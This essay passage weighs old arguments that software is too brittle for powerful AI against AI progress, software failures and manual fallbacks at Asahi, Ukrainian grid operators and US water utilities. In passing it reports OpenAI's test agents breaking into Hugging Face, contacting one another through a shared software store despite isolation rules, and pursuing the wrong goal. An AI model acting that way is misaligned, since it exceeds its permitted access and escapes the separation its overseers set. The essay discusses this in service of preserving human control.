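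In a later Cato Unbound essay, *The Gory Antigora*, Lanier argued that a small change to an organism's genes usually makes little or no difference to its body, whereas a small change to a program too often makes it crash. Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, objected in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can be disastrous, and that most victims of human genetic defects die unseen in the womb. He also thought that Lanier had mistaken the faults of Microsoft Windows for faults of software in general. Users of Linux and Apple computers had much less trouble, so Raymond considered robust software difficult to engineer but attainable.

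Raymond is right that living things can be brittle, but Lanier had said only that small genetic changes are seldom fatal. Few programs would survive random changes to their text that well. Raymond also criticized "lock-in", Lanier's term for old software becoming too expensive to replace once newer software depends on it. He called this a myth because a monopolist who keeps raising prices eventually drives customers away. That answers a worry about Microsoft, but it doesn't apply to free software, which can stay in place for decades because millions of other programs rely on it.

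### A program that nobody wrote

Lanier thought that "someone is going to have to write the software" that starts machines on the path to superintelligence, and that people had shown no sign of being able to. He considered whether programs could instead evolve by random variation and selection, but concluded that "while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code". Researchers had been trying this for more than a decade, with some impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general.

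That premise no longer holds for language models. People still write the code that trains and runs a model, but a competent programmer can fit its core into a few hundred lines. The model's abilities are in its weights, which are set during training. No one has to plan how the weights fit together or reconcile them with code someone else wrote twenty years earlier.

Weights also bend before they break. If training changes the weights w by a small amount δ, the model's output f changes by roughly

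f(x; w + δ) − f(x; w) ≈ δ · ∇f(x; w),

where ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small δ gives a small change in output. Engineers exploit this when they round every weight to a few digits to save memory, which usually makes a model only slightly worse. Rounding every number in an ordinary program's machine code would destroy it.

In *The Gory Antigora*, Lanier wrote that evolution works because small changes in genes have small effects, which gives it "a meaningful signal" to follow, and that ordinary software is too brittle to provide one. Neural networks do provide such a signal, and training follows it. Lanier also wrote that his forecast would fail if someone found a way to get rid of brittleness, and he warned against believing every computer scientist who claimed to have done so. Training made it possible to build an intelligent system without putting the intelligence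 into an ordinary program, but it did not make ordinary programs less brittle.

The rule about fast and slow layers has failed too. Most large models run on Linux, which is more or less the arrangement that Lanier considered and rejected. Within a few years, these models have gone from writing clumsy paragraphs to proving theorems, while Linux has changed very little. One of Lanier's own examples of slow and fast layers, nature and nurture in the human mind, was already a counterexample in 2000, because human culture had gone from stone tools to computers with nearly the same genes.

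He was right that the resources needed grow faster than the results. Each gain in a language model's accuracy has tended to require multiplying the computing power, not adding a fixed amount. Companies have managed this with better chips, better training methods and a great deal of money.

### Vinge's signs of failure

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, the arrival of beings that surpass people in every intellectual and creative way. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called this the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he said a good planner considers alternatives. One he found plausible was that "we never figure out how to 'do the software'". He made doubts like Lanier's easier to test by listing the symptoms people would see in that case, during a period he named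 the Age of Failed Dreams. By "strong AI" he meant human-level AI, not Searle's claim about minds.

| Vinge's symptom | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating software remains the province of software engineering | Partly true. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but engineers direct and review it |
| Projects that try to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly | False. AI models use more computing power than almost anything else and have kept improving |
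| Some projects fail so deeply that the only option is to walk away | True of some conventional projects, such as the English health service's national computer programme, which the government began to dismantle in 2011 |
| Large projects for total automation fail spectacularly | Mostly false. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, although failures of shared software have become very large |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls, and manufacturers slow down | False. AI companies compete for the most advanced chips |
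| Research in related materials science stagnates | No sign of it |
| Data storage keeps improving longest, leaving huge databases that no software can exploit properly | False. Training a language model is a way of exploiting them |
| Most people are not surprised that strong AI never arrives | False. The argument is now about how soon it will arrive and whether it already has |

Vinge's list is a fair test because he wrote it before anyone knew the answers and wasn't trying to win an argument. Most of the symptoms are absent, and demand for hardware has moved in the opposite direction from the one he listed. Two symptoms are partly present, and they concern how much software still depends on engineers and how badly large systems can fail. Projects have also been abandoned, but abandoned projects of that kind were already familiar in 2007.

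### How much of the work AI can do

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures how long a software job AI can complete. Its testers time skilled people on a large set of tasks and then give the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fit a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

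The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Forecasters who follow the subject closely have underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's middle estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

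The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 12-hour estimate a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few very long tasks and testers had often guessed how long those would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the case against Lanier rests on that trend.

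A 50% success rate is also far below what anyone would accept from an airline or a bank. With b = 1 in the formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about seven hours, and 99% of the time on jobs of about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones would distort it. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar, though. Models also do noticeably worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks the result.

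They are weaker still at work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

AI companies' own records show something similar. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change from people copying snippets out of a chatbot to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It says that AI which designs its own successor without human help is "not there yet". At Google DeepMind, AI also wrote most of the production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code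 changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress at that time.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed a month later, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check such statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

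So Vinge's first symptom is fading but has not gone. People still decide what to build and whether the result is good enough, while machines write most of the code and do a growing share of the thinking. That already refutes the forecast of a planet of helpdesks, which assumed that only people could maintain software. But it doesn't make software any less unwieldy. According to Anthropic's filing, its engineers contribute more than 45 times as much code each day as they did in 2024, and no one can read that much code with the same care.

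### Parnas on missile defence

David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on how to divide large programs into parts, had a different worry. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles with weapons on the ground and in space. Parnas joined a panel that advised on its computers, resigned in June 1985, and published his reasons that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that even if someone could write the software, nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting it.

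Parnas's explanation of why software is unreliable resembles Lanier's idea of brittleness but is more exact. Engineers can test a bridge or an amplifier at a few points because its behaviour is continuous and will be similar at the points in between. A digital computer jumps between separate states, and a large program has far more of them than anyone could examine, so a correct result for one input doesn't guarantee a correct result for the next. Programmers usually cope by releasing a program and correcting the mistakes users report.

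That would not have been possible with missile defence, because no one could test the system against a realistic nuclear attack. The designers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like or which of their own computers would survive. The battle would also be over before anyone could correct an error.

A standard calculation shows how much testing trust requires. Suppose a program fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, testers need enough clean runs to bring this down to 0.05 at that limit, which works out at about

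p < 3/n.

Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, under real conditions, to show that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. Parnas expected them to get no such runs for a nuclear attack.

The panel he had left, known as the Eastport Study Group, concluded in December 1985 that much depended on the design. It argued that if the defence consisted of many loosely connected parts, engineers could test each part separately, and an error in one would not make the others fail. Parnas answered that the parts would still have to share information and weapons, and that no one could test their combined behaviour. The United States never built the system, so the dispute was not settled in practice.

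A smaller missile defence showed what he meant. The Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a stored value for 1/10 that was too small by about 0.000000095. The error seemed harmless. But by 25 February 1991 a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had grown to

100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

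An incoming Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The battery searched the wrong part of the sky and did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. The designers had expected crews to move Patriot batteries often and never to run them for so long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Parnas also thought that using AI would make matters worse. Programmers built the expert programs of his day by trial and error, adding a rule for each case that had gone wrong, and he thought this produced behaviour nobody understood well enough to trust. Neural networks are far more capable, but his complaint applies to them at least as much.

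### Three recent failures

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine update to the software that guards its customers' computers. The update referred to the 21st item in a list, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing item from memory outside the list, and because it runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the fault because they always used a setting that ignored the 21st item. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers could not start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

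This is the brittleness Lanier described. It also supports Vinge's remark in his talk that human air-traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but one fault in a system that ran without people could make twelve collide at once. Unlike people, who tend to make different mistakes at different times, copies of a program all make the same mistake together.

Amazon's online shop went down for several hours in March 2026, one of a series of incidents, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had named changes made using generative AI as a factor in a series of failures. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Whatever AI's role, the outage suggests that even one of the world's most experienced software companies still breaks its own systems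 when it changes them, and AI allows companies to make many more changes. Because Amazon disputes the briefing's account, the case is poor evidence that AI writes worse code than people do.

PHP, a programming language from the 1990s, runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

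Lanier could cite PHP as a clear case of lock-in, since so many sites depend on it that replacing it is hardly possible. But AI found flaws that human reviewers had missed, and the maintainers fixed them. The same ability helps both defenders and attackers, so the outcome depends on who is quicker.

These failures were so disruptive because the software works nearly all the time and people have come to rely on it. None of them suggests that large software is too unwieldy to build. Kurzweil's example of landing software is still valid. Software can be more reliable than people when engineers know what it should do, change it slowly and test it under realistic conditions. Parnas's argument applies where these requirements aren't met.

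### Proof instead of testing

Since no one can test every case, some computer scientists prove that a program is correct. This is called formal verification. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what program P should do, and then proves something of the form

for every input x: if x meets condition A, then P(x) meets condition B.

Such a proof covers all inputs, including those no tester would think of. In 2009 Australian researchers completed one for seL4, the small core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had fed millions of random programs to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found errors in every compiler they tried. The errors they found in CompCert, a mostly verified compiler, were all in the parts without a proof.

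Formal verification is rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 proof took about twenty person-years. AI is now changing that, since agents that could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days can also write proofs about programs. Verification would have suited the CrowdStrike fault well, because "never read beyond the end of a list" is an easy condition to state. If such proofs come to require little work, much of the brittleness Lanier described will turn out to have come from the limits of human effort.

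But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave something out. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of names and specifies that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. That omission is easy to spot and fix. But Parnas argued in 1985 that nobody could specify what a missile defence system should do against an enemy whose tactics they did not know, so there was nothing definite to prove.

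The problem is hardest with trained models. The code that runs them is short enough to verify, but a proof would show only that the computer multiplies the weights correctly. People want to know that an agent will do what they intend and harm nobody, and no one has managed to state that as a mathematical condition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the computers running them carried out every instruction correctly.

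Engineers can instead verify the barriers around a model, such as the rule that agents in separate tests must not exchange messages. This helps because such rules are much simpler to define than good conduct. But OpenAI's agents found one another through their shared software store. A proof about the barriers would have helped only if someone had thought to include the store in what had to be separated.

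### Building a thing and controlling it

Near the end of his manifesto, Lanier called the features of computers that drive people crazy "the best insurance our species has for long term survival", because they would make the most dangerous technologies slow and expensive to develop. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from a race of superintelligent robots.

In 2000 this was a reasonable hope. If people had to write an intelligent program line by line, they would need to understand software well enough to make it work, which would also help them control it. Without that understanding, they could not have built powerful AI. Training removed the need for it, so a company can now build a system that outperforms its own engineers at many tasks but whose behavior no one can predict in untested situations.

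People may therefore be able to build software that is too unwieldy to control. Parnas's reasons for distrusting software are as strong as ever. Powerful AI would face situations that its makers could not rehearse, it would act faster than people could intervene, and nobody would have a complete specification to check it against.

A supporter of Lanier can reply that such an AI would itself depend on brittle data centres and networks, so it would keep running into the same faults as everyone else. It sometimes would, but brittle software elsewhere would also help any system that is good at finding flaws, as the models that examined PHP were, because an intruder needs only one of the flaws that a defender has to close. A crash is also not much of a safeguard once hospitals, banks and airlines depend on the system that crashes. Someone who is sure that people will never master complex software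 therefore has good reason to fear powerful AI, and to want essential services that staff can still run by hand.

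## Asahi and the utilities: running essential services by hand

People who distrust software often conclude that societies should keep low-tech fallbacks, which are ways of running a service by hand, on paper, with cash or with simple hardware when digital systems fail. The reasoning is short:

1. Large software systems will sometimes fail, through accident or attack.
2. Water, power, food supplies and hospitals now depend on them.
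3. People cannot go without these services for as long as repairs may take.
4. Therefore societies should keep ways of running essential services without the software.

Lanier's and Parnas's reasons for distrusting software support this argument, and so do failures such as the CrowdStrike crash. The argument requires only that software be unreliable, whether or not anyone can build powerful AI. Someone who expects powerful AI within a year can accept it, and has further reasons to, because AI helps attackers find flaws and companies are giving it control of more equipment. The usefulness of a hand-operated pump is also not evidence that machines cannot match people.

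The argument does need the fallback to work at the moment when the software doesn't. If S is a failure of the software and F a failure of the fallback, then

P(both fail) = P(S) × P(F | S).

Suppose the software fails on one day in 100 and the fallback on one day in 20. If the failures are independent, both happen together on one day in 2,000. If the fallback uses the same network as the software, it almost always fails when the software does, so customers lose the service on almost one day in 100, nearly as often as they would with no fallback.

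### How Asahi went back to paper

Asahi sells about 40% of Japan's beer. According to its *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026), an intruder entered its network through equipment at one of its sites about ten days before anyone noticed. The intruder exploited a password weakness to gain administrator access, then explored Asahi's servers, mainly after working hours. On 29 September 2025, the intruder released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

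Systems began to fail at about 7 a.m. By 11 a.m. staff had disconnected the network. They then cut the links between about 300 sites and shut down everything in the data centre. The ransomware had encrypted only some of the servers and computers, but Asahi's own containment measures made all its business systems unavailable, including those for orders and shipments.

Most of Asahi's 30 factories in Japan stopped production on a Monday. By Wednesday, Campbell and Okasaka reported for Reuters, employees were visiting customers and writing down orders by hand, and the first of those orders shipped on Friday. Asahi stopped taking new orders for alcohol so it could ship existing ones. In the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*, a wholesaler describes faxing handwritten orders and getting a fax back when the lorries were ready. He was receiving 10–20% of his usual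 supply.

Kenji Hamada, the president of Asahi's Japanese business, later said that the company had gone back to the Showa era, the reign of Emperor Hirohito from 1926 to 1989. But Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026) mentions that staff also used spreadsheets. The fallback only had to avoid the computers that had failed, not all computers.

### What paper did and did not achieve

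Asahi's sales figures are an unusually good measure of how much a large company can do by hand. The October figures come from Best's *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (2025), most of the November figures from Insurance Journal's *Asahi Sales Drop Worsens as Cyber Hack Disruption Lingers* (2025), and the full-quarter figures from Asahi. Each figure is a percentage of revenue in the same period of 2024.

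| Business | October 2025 | November 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and other alcohol | over 90% | upper 70s | low 80s |
| Soft drinks | about 60% | about 75% | about 70% |
| Food | under 80% | about 90% | about 90% |

Asahi reached its October figure for beer by shipping only about 10% of its usual range, concentrating on bestsellers such as Super Dry. Its food business gave priority to infant formula and baby food. These were sensible choices. A manual system that can handle only a tenth of the usual products can still supply most of what people want, and protect what matters most, if staff choose the right products.

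October's figures also made the manual system look better than it was, because customers rushed to order when shipments resumed. Just Drinks (2025) reports that Asahi blamed November's larger fall partly on the end of that rush and partly on limits on shipping year-end gifts. The quarterly figures are a fairer measure, though they include most of December, and electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December. Delivery times did not return to normal until February 2026.

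Customers who couldn't get Asahi's beer could buy another brewer's. Its rival Kirin sold 19% more beer in October than a year earlier. In December, according to Jiji Press (2026), Asahi's beer sales fell by more than 20% while the combined sales volume of the other three big brewers rose by 2%. A household whose tap runs dry can't switch to another supplier in the same way.

Paper did not keep the intruder out, and by February 2026 Asahi had confirmed that personal information about some 115,000 employees, business partners and others had been exposed. Handwritten orders also couldn't replace the company's accounts, and Asahi (2025) postponed its quarterly results. Its full-year core operating profit fell by 4.6%, but BeverageDaily's *Asahi profit dips after Japan cyberattack, Europe weather woes* (2026) also mentions weak demand in Poland and bad weather in the Czech Republic, so the attack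 was not the only cause.

Newsweek rightly distinguishes preventing an attack from surviving one. Japan's attachment to paper may have helped Asahi improvise more quickly after the attack, but it didn't make the company hard to attack. We can't tell from one case whether paper helped, and a foreign brewer with pens and telephones could have done much the same.

Working by hand also made the repair safer. A company that can sell nothing without its computers has a strong reason to pay the ransom, or to reconnect its systems before anyone has checked them properly. Asahi was still shipping some beer, so it could wait. Its *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) describes about two months of containing the ransomware, restoring systems and strengthening security.

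### The Ukrainian grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine caused the first power cut publicly attributed to hacking. The United States government later attributed the operation to the Russian state. A team from several US government agencies and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation travelled to Ukraine to interview the companies' staff. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the team's account, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now publishes.

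The attackers logged in remotely, apparently with stolen passwords, and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. They did this at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. Then they tried to slow the repairs by erasing files that computers needed to start, corrupting the devices that passed commands to the substations, and scheduling the backup power supplies for the companies' servers to switch off. In one case they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

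The companies switched to manual operation, sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. One company reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. Teaching material from LMU, a German university, gives a range of one to six hours for all the outages.

The attackers had destroyed the means of sending commands to the breakers but not the breakers themselves, so workers at the substations could still operate them with manual switches, without the network. If the breakers had worked only by remote control, customers would have had to wait for engineers to repair or replace the damaged devices.

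Ukraine's grid was partly automated, so the evidence only partly supports the view that the country was lucky to have an old-fashioned one. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, points out that the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely. The attackers used these modern controls, while the crews used the older ones that the companies had kept.

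Ukraine's crews restored power in hours, while Asahi needed months to return to normal, partly because the work was so different. The 50 substations served an average of about 4,500 of the 225,000 customers each, so one successful visit could restore power to thousands of homes, and a breaker stays closed once a worker closes it. Asahi's staff had to write out new orders every day. Manual work is therefore a much better substitute when a few physical actions keep a service going than when the service is mostly processing information.

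Even with the power back on, all three companies were still running under constraints two months later. SANS and E-ISAC also rate the blackout as small on a national scale, since it affected few of Ukraine's consumers, and only briefly. Restoring power by hand would have been much harder if crews had needed to reach thousands of substations at once.

### American water in the summer of 2026

Utilities across the United States had to use manual controls in July 2026 after hackers attacked programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, open valves and add chemicals. The attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, and utilities in at least 12 states overall, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026). Authorities suspect groups linked to Iran. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities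 Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that were exposed to the internet, most often through a controller connected to a cellular modem.

In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived one Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The town asked residents to use less water and drew on a local storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

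The tank was as much a part of the fallback as the pump. If a tank holds V litres, customers use d litres an hour and crews can supply m litres an hour by hand, the tank lasts

V / (d − m) hours, as long as d is greater than m.

A tank that holds eight hours of normal use will last 16 hours if crews can supply half of normal demand, or if they can supply nothing but residents halve their use. Stored water is a buffer, like the cans on a shop's shelves, and it gives people time to find the fault and reach the right valve.

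Automated systems at two New Jersey water utilities went down and left operators temporarily blind, in the words of ABC7 New York's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026). Staff switched to manual operation, and the state reported that customers had safe water throughout. Elsewhere, some places lost water pressure or had flooding, and Clayton County in Georgia told residents to boil their water for a few hours until tests confirmed that it was safe.

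These cases are good evidence that manual control can keep water running through a crude attack, but weaker evidence about skilled attackers. Alec Davison, an analyst at the water industry's information-sharing centre, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the hackers used unsophisticated methods against controllers with weak passwords or none. The hackers locked operators out, which was easy to notice. A more dangerous attacker could change a controller's program so that the screens looked normal while the plant added too much of a chemical. Staff can't take over if they don't know anything is wrong, so a utility also needs a way to check the water without relying on the same controllers, such as testing samples by hand.

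### What governments ask for

The Ukrainian attack influenced American law. In December 2019 Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of the annual defence bill. It created a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and energy companies that volunteered would look for weaknesses in the grid and test ways to isolate its most important controls. These included analog devices, which don't run software, and controls that a person has to operate by hand. The senators behind the act argued that manual technology had saved Ukraine from a worse blackout. The act provided for research but didn't require any utility to install or keep a manual switch.

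CISA went further in May 2026 with CI Fortify, an initiative for critical infrastructure (CI). The agency asks operators to prepare for a conflict in which they can't rely on telephone networks, the internet, suppliers or service companies (TechInformed). They should be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months" (CISA, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive), and should practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. The American Hospital Association (2026) passed the same advice on to hospitals.

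Isolating a power station means disconnecting its computers from everything outside while continuing to use them. Staff switch to manual operation when those computers have failed too, or when a task needs information that came over a link that is now cut. The idea came from Australia, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published detailed guidance with CISA and other partners on 28 July, while American towns were dealing with the water attacks.

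Under that guidance, operators first identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver their service. They decide which customers matter most, such as military sites and other essential services, and set a target for serving them, in megawatts or in gallons of water a day. They then trace every connection between the vital systems and anything else, and plan to cut those connections in stages. In the guidance's example, an imaginary electricity company first blocks access for staff who work from home and finally disconnects its control systems completely. Operators should keep a printed copy of the plan and test all their vital systems together, because testing only a few can miss ways they depend on one another.

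The targets are the most useful part because a utility can test them, for example by checking whether it can supply two million gallons a day to a hospital and its neighbourhood. A promise to "go manual" is too vague to test. A target also lets a utility plan for less than full service, as Asahi did when it put baby food first.

Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* (2025) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to keep their emergency plans offline or on paper, and to arrange other ways of reaching people and keeping records if email fails. The number of attacks that the centre classed as nationally significant had risen from 89 to 204. The advice costs very little to follow, and a company that stores its recovery plan only on its network cannot read the plan when the network is down.

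After the water attacks, officials and utilities focused mainly on keeping attackers out. Federal agencies told operators to take controllers off the open internet and replace weak passwords. New York offered $9 million in grants, mostly for security assessments, firewalls and response plans, and an industry association asked Congress for a body to develop common standards. The federal agencies also recommended a low-tech measure. Many controllers have a physical switch, and if an operator leaves it in the "run" position, a remote attacker can't easily change the program.

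This emphasis is reasonable, since many of the attacks would have failed against basic security. But some officials want more attention to what happens after an attack. "Things will go down," the acting US federal information security chief, Michael Duffy, told a conference that August (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Canada has started asking operators to identify the smallest set of systems they need to keep going, under the name Minimum Vital Canada.

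### When AI runs the controls

Manual operation may become harder as utilities adopt AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which created security problems they still struggle with. It warns that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, transport and communications, and that as AI replaces workers it will leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course." The paper recommends acting now, because changes will be far more expensive once AI is built in.

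Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add that AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can describe struggle when one failure causes another and events go beyond their training assumptions, which is another example of distribution shift. They recommend "bounded autonomy", in which people limit what an AI may do on its own. The best models of late 2026 handle unfamiliar problems much better than earlier ones did, so this difficulty may shrink. But Parnas's complaint about missile defence still applies, because a utility can't rehearse a real national emergency to check whether its AI would cope.

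A supporter of automation could reply that AI will often handle a crisis better than people who haven't touched a valve in years. That may well be true of ordinary faults. AI can also help defend against attacks. McLaughlin mentions a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency to train AI agents that protect water systems from attackers in real time. Such agents would react far faster than a town's two operators.

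But an AI in a distant data centre is a poor last resort. As Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so it depends on the same services it helps to run. A model on a computer inside the plant would avoid some of these dependencies. It would still not help if the fault were in the model, or if many utilities used the same model and it made the same mistake everywhere.

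People also need a fallback if they want to be able to turn an AI off. Asahi could shut down its data centre because its staff could do some of the work without it. A utility that suspects its AI of pursuing the wrong goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, will hesitate to switch it off if the taps would run dry an hour later. People hand more work to more capable AI, which makes a fallback more important. Someone who expects powerful AI therefore has more reason to want manual controls than someone who thinks it impossible.

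### Skills, staff and capacity

Manual operation depends on people who know how to do it, and skills fade. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skill at handling the controls had held up fairly well, but they had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. If the same pattern holds at water plants, operators who are out of practice may remember how to turn a valve but not know which one to turn or what will happen downstream.

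Many utilities also have very few people. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. Chris Hughes, whom McLaughlin quotes, is one of just two operators in Cavendish, Vermont. A week has 168 hours, so a single post that someone must fill day and night takes

168 / 40 = 4.2

people working 40 hours each, before anyone goes on holiday or falls ill. Two operators sharing it would each have to work 84 hours a week. A company that had to staff 50 substations continuously would need about 210 people. Not every manual system needs this, since a small town may be able to fill its tank once a day and send the operator home. But it explains why a utility that handles a few hours of manual work easily could be exhausted after a month of it.

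Neighbouring utilities can lend workers after a storm, but a widespread attack would leave them short of workers too. In December 2024 the American research organisation MITRE brought together more than 200 people from 70 organisations to talk through a long cyber conflict. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* warns that agreements to help one another may fail, workers may have to look after their own families, and the telephone calls that many plans rely on may not get through. According to the Australian guidance, operators can also expect to compete for repair engineers, fuel and chemicals. MITRE calls training for manual operation "a must".

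Working by hand also delivers less, and in some services a shortfall is dangerous. Drinkers in Tokyo could put up with fewer kinds of beer, but a ransomware attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals caused severe disruption and, according to Digital Watch, contributed to at least one patient's death. Hospitals can write test results on paper, but paper can't replace the lost capacity when a laboratory can process only a fraction of its normal samples. In such cases the fallback has to include spare capacity, such as another laboratory.

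### Old is not the same as simple

Much of the equipment that attackers reached in July was old, though some people take these incidents as an argument for keeping old equipment. McLaughlin quotes security specialists who describe decades-old controllers that can't be updated on demand, sometimes because no fix exists. In August, American agencies warned that attackers using AI were looking for outdated Siemens controllers connected to the internet. An old computer on a network is about the worst choice available, because its flaws are known and attackers can reach it easily.

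Having no remote access protects a plant, as does having someone who can run it when its computers fail. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he loves technology but has deliberately kept remote connections out of his own system, because securing them would take too much money, time and expertise. That is a sensible trade-off for a small plant, but isolated computers miss security updates, and staff who carry files in on memory sticks can bring malware in with them.

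People can easily mistake old technology for safe technology, as with the fax machine. Newsweek reports that 74% of American hospitals surveyed in 2025 often or sometimes sent patient records by post or fax. Many hospital fax machines are now printers on the hospital's network, and some fax services run over the internet. In 2018 researchers at the security company Check Point showed how attackers could exploit flaws in the fax function of certain HP printers to take over the machine, and perhaps reach the network behind it. A networked fax machine can therefore let an attacker in, and it can fail along with the systems it is meant to back up. A machine with its own telephone line and no network connection is a better fallback, provided the line still works.

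Managers can find such hidden connections by switching things off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* proposes a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which poorly funded utilities run by hand. This would test much more than MITRE's tabletop exercise, in which participants discussed a crisis without operating any equipment. Braham's workers showed that a small crew can take over a pump within hours, but CISA is asking for weeks to months of manual operation. A one-day drill is too short to show whether a utility has enough people for that. To find out, the utility would have to run by hand long enough to need its second and third shifts.

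## Cash and offline payments: what a fallback is worth

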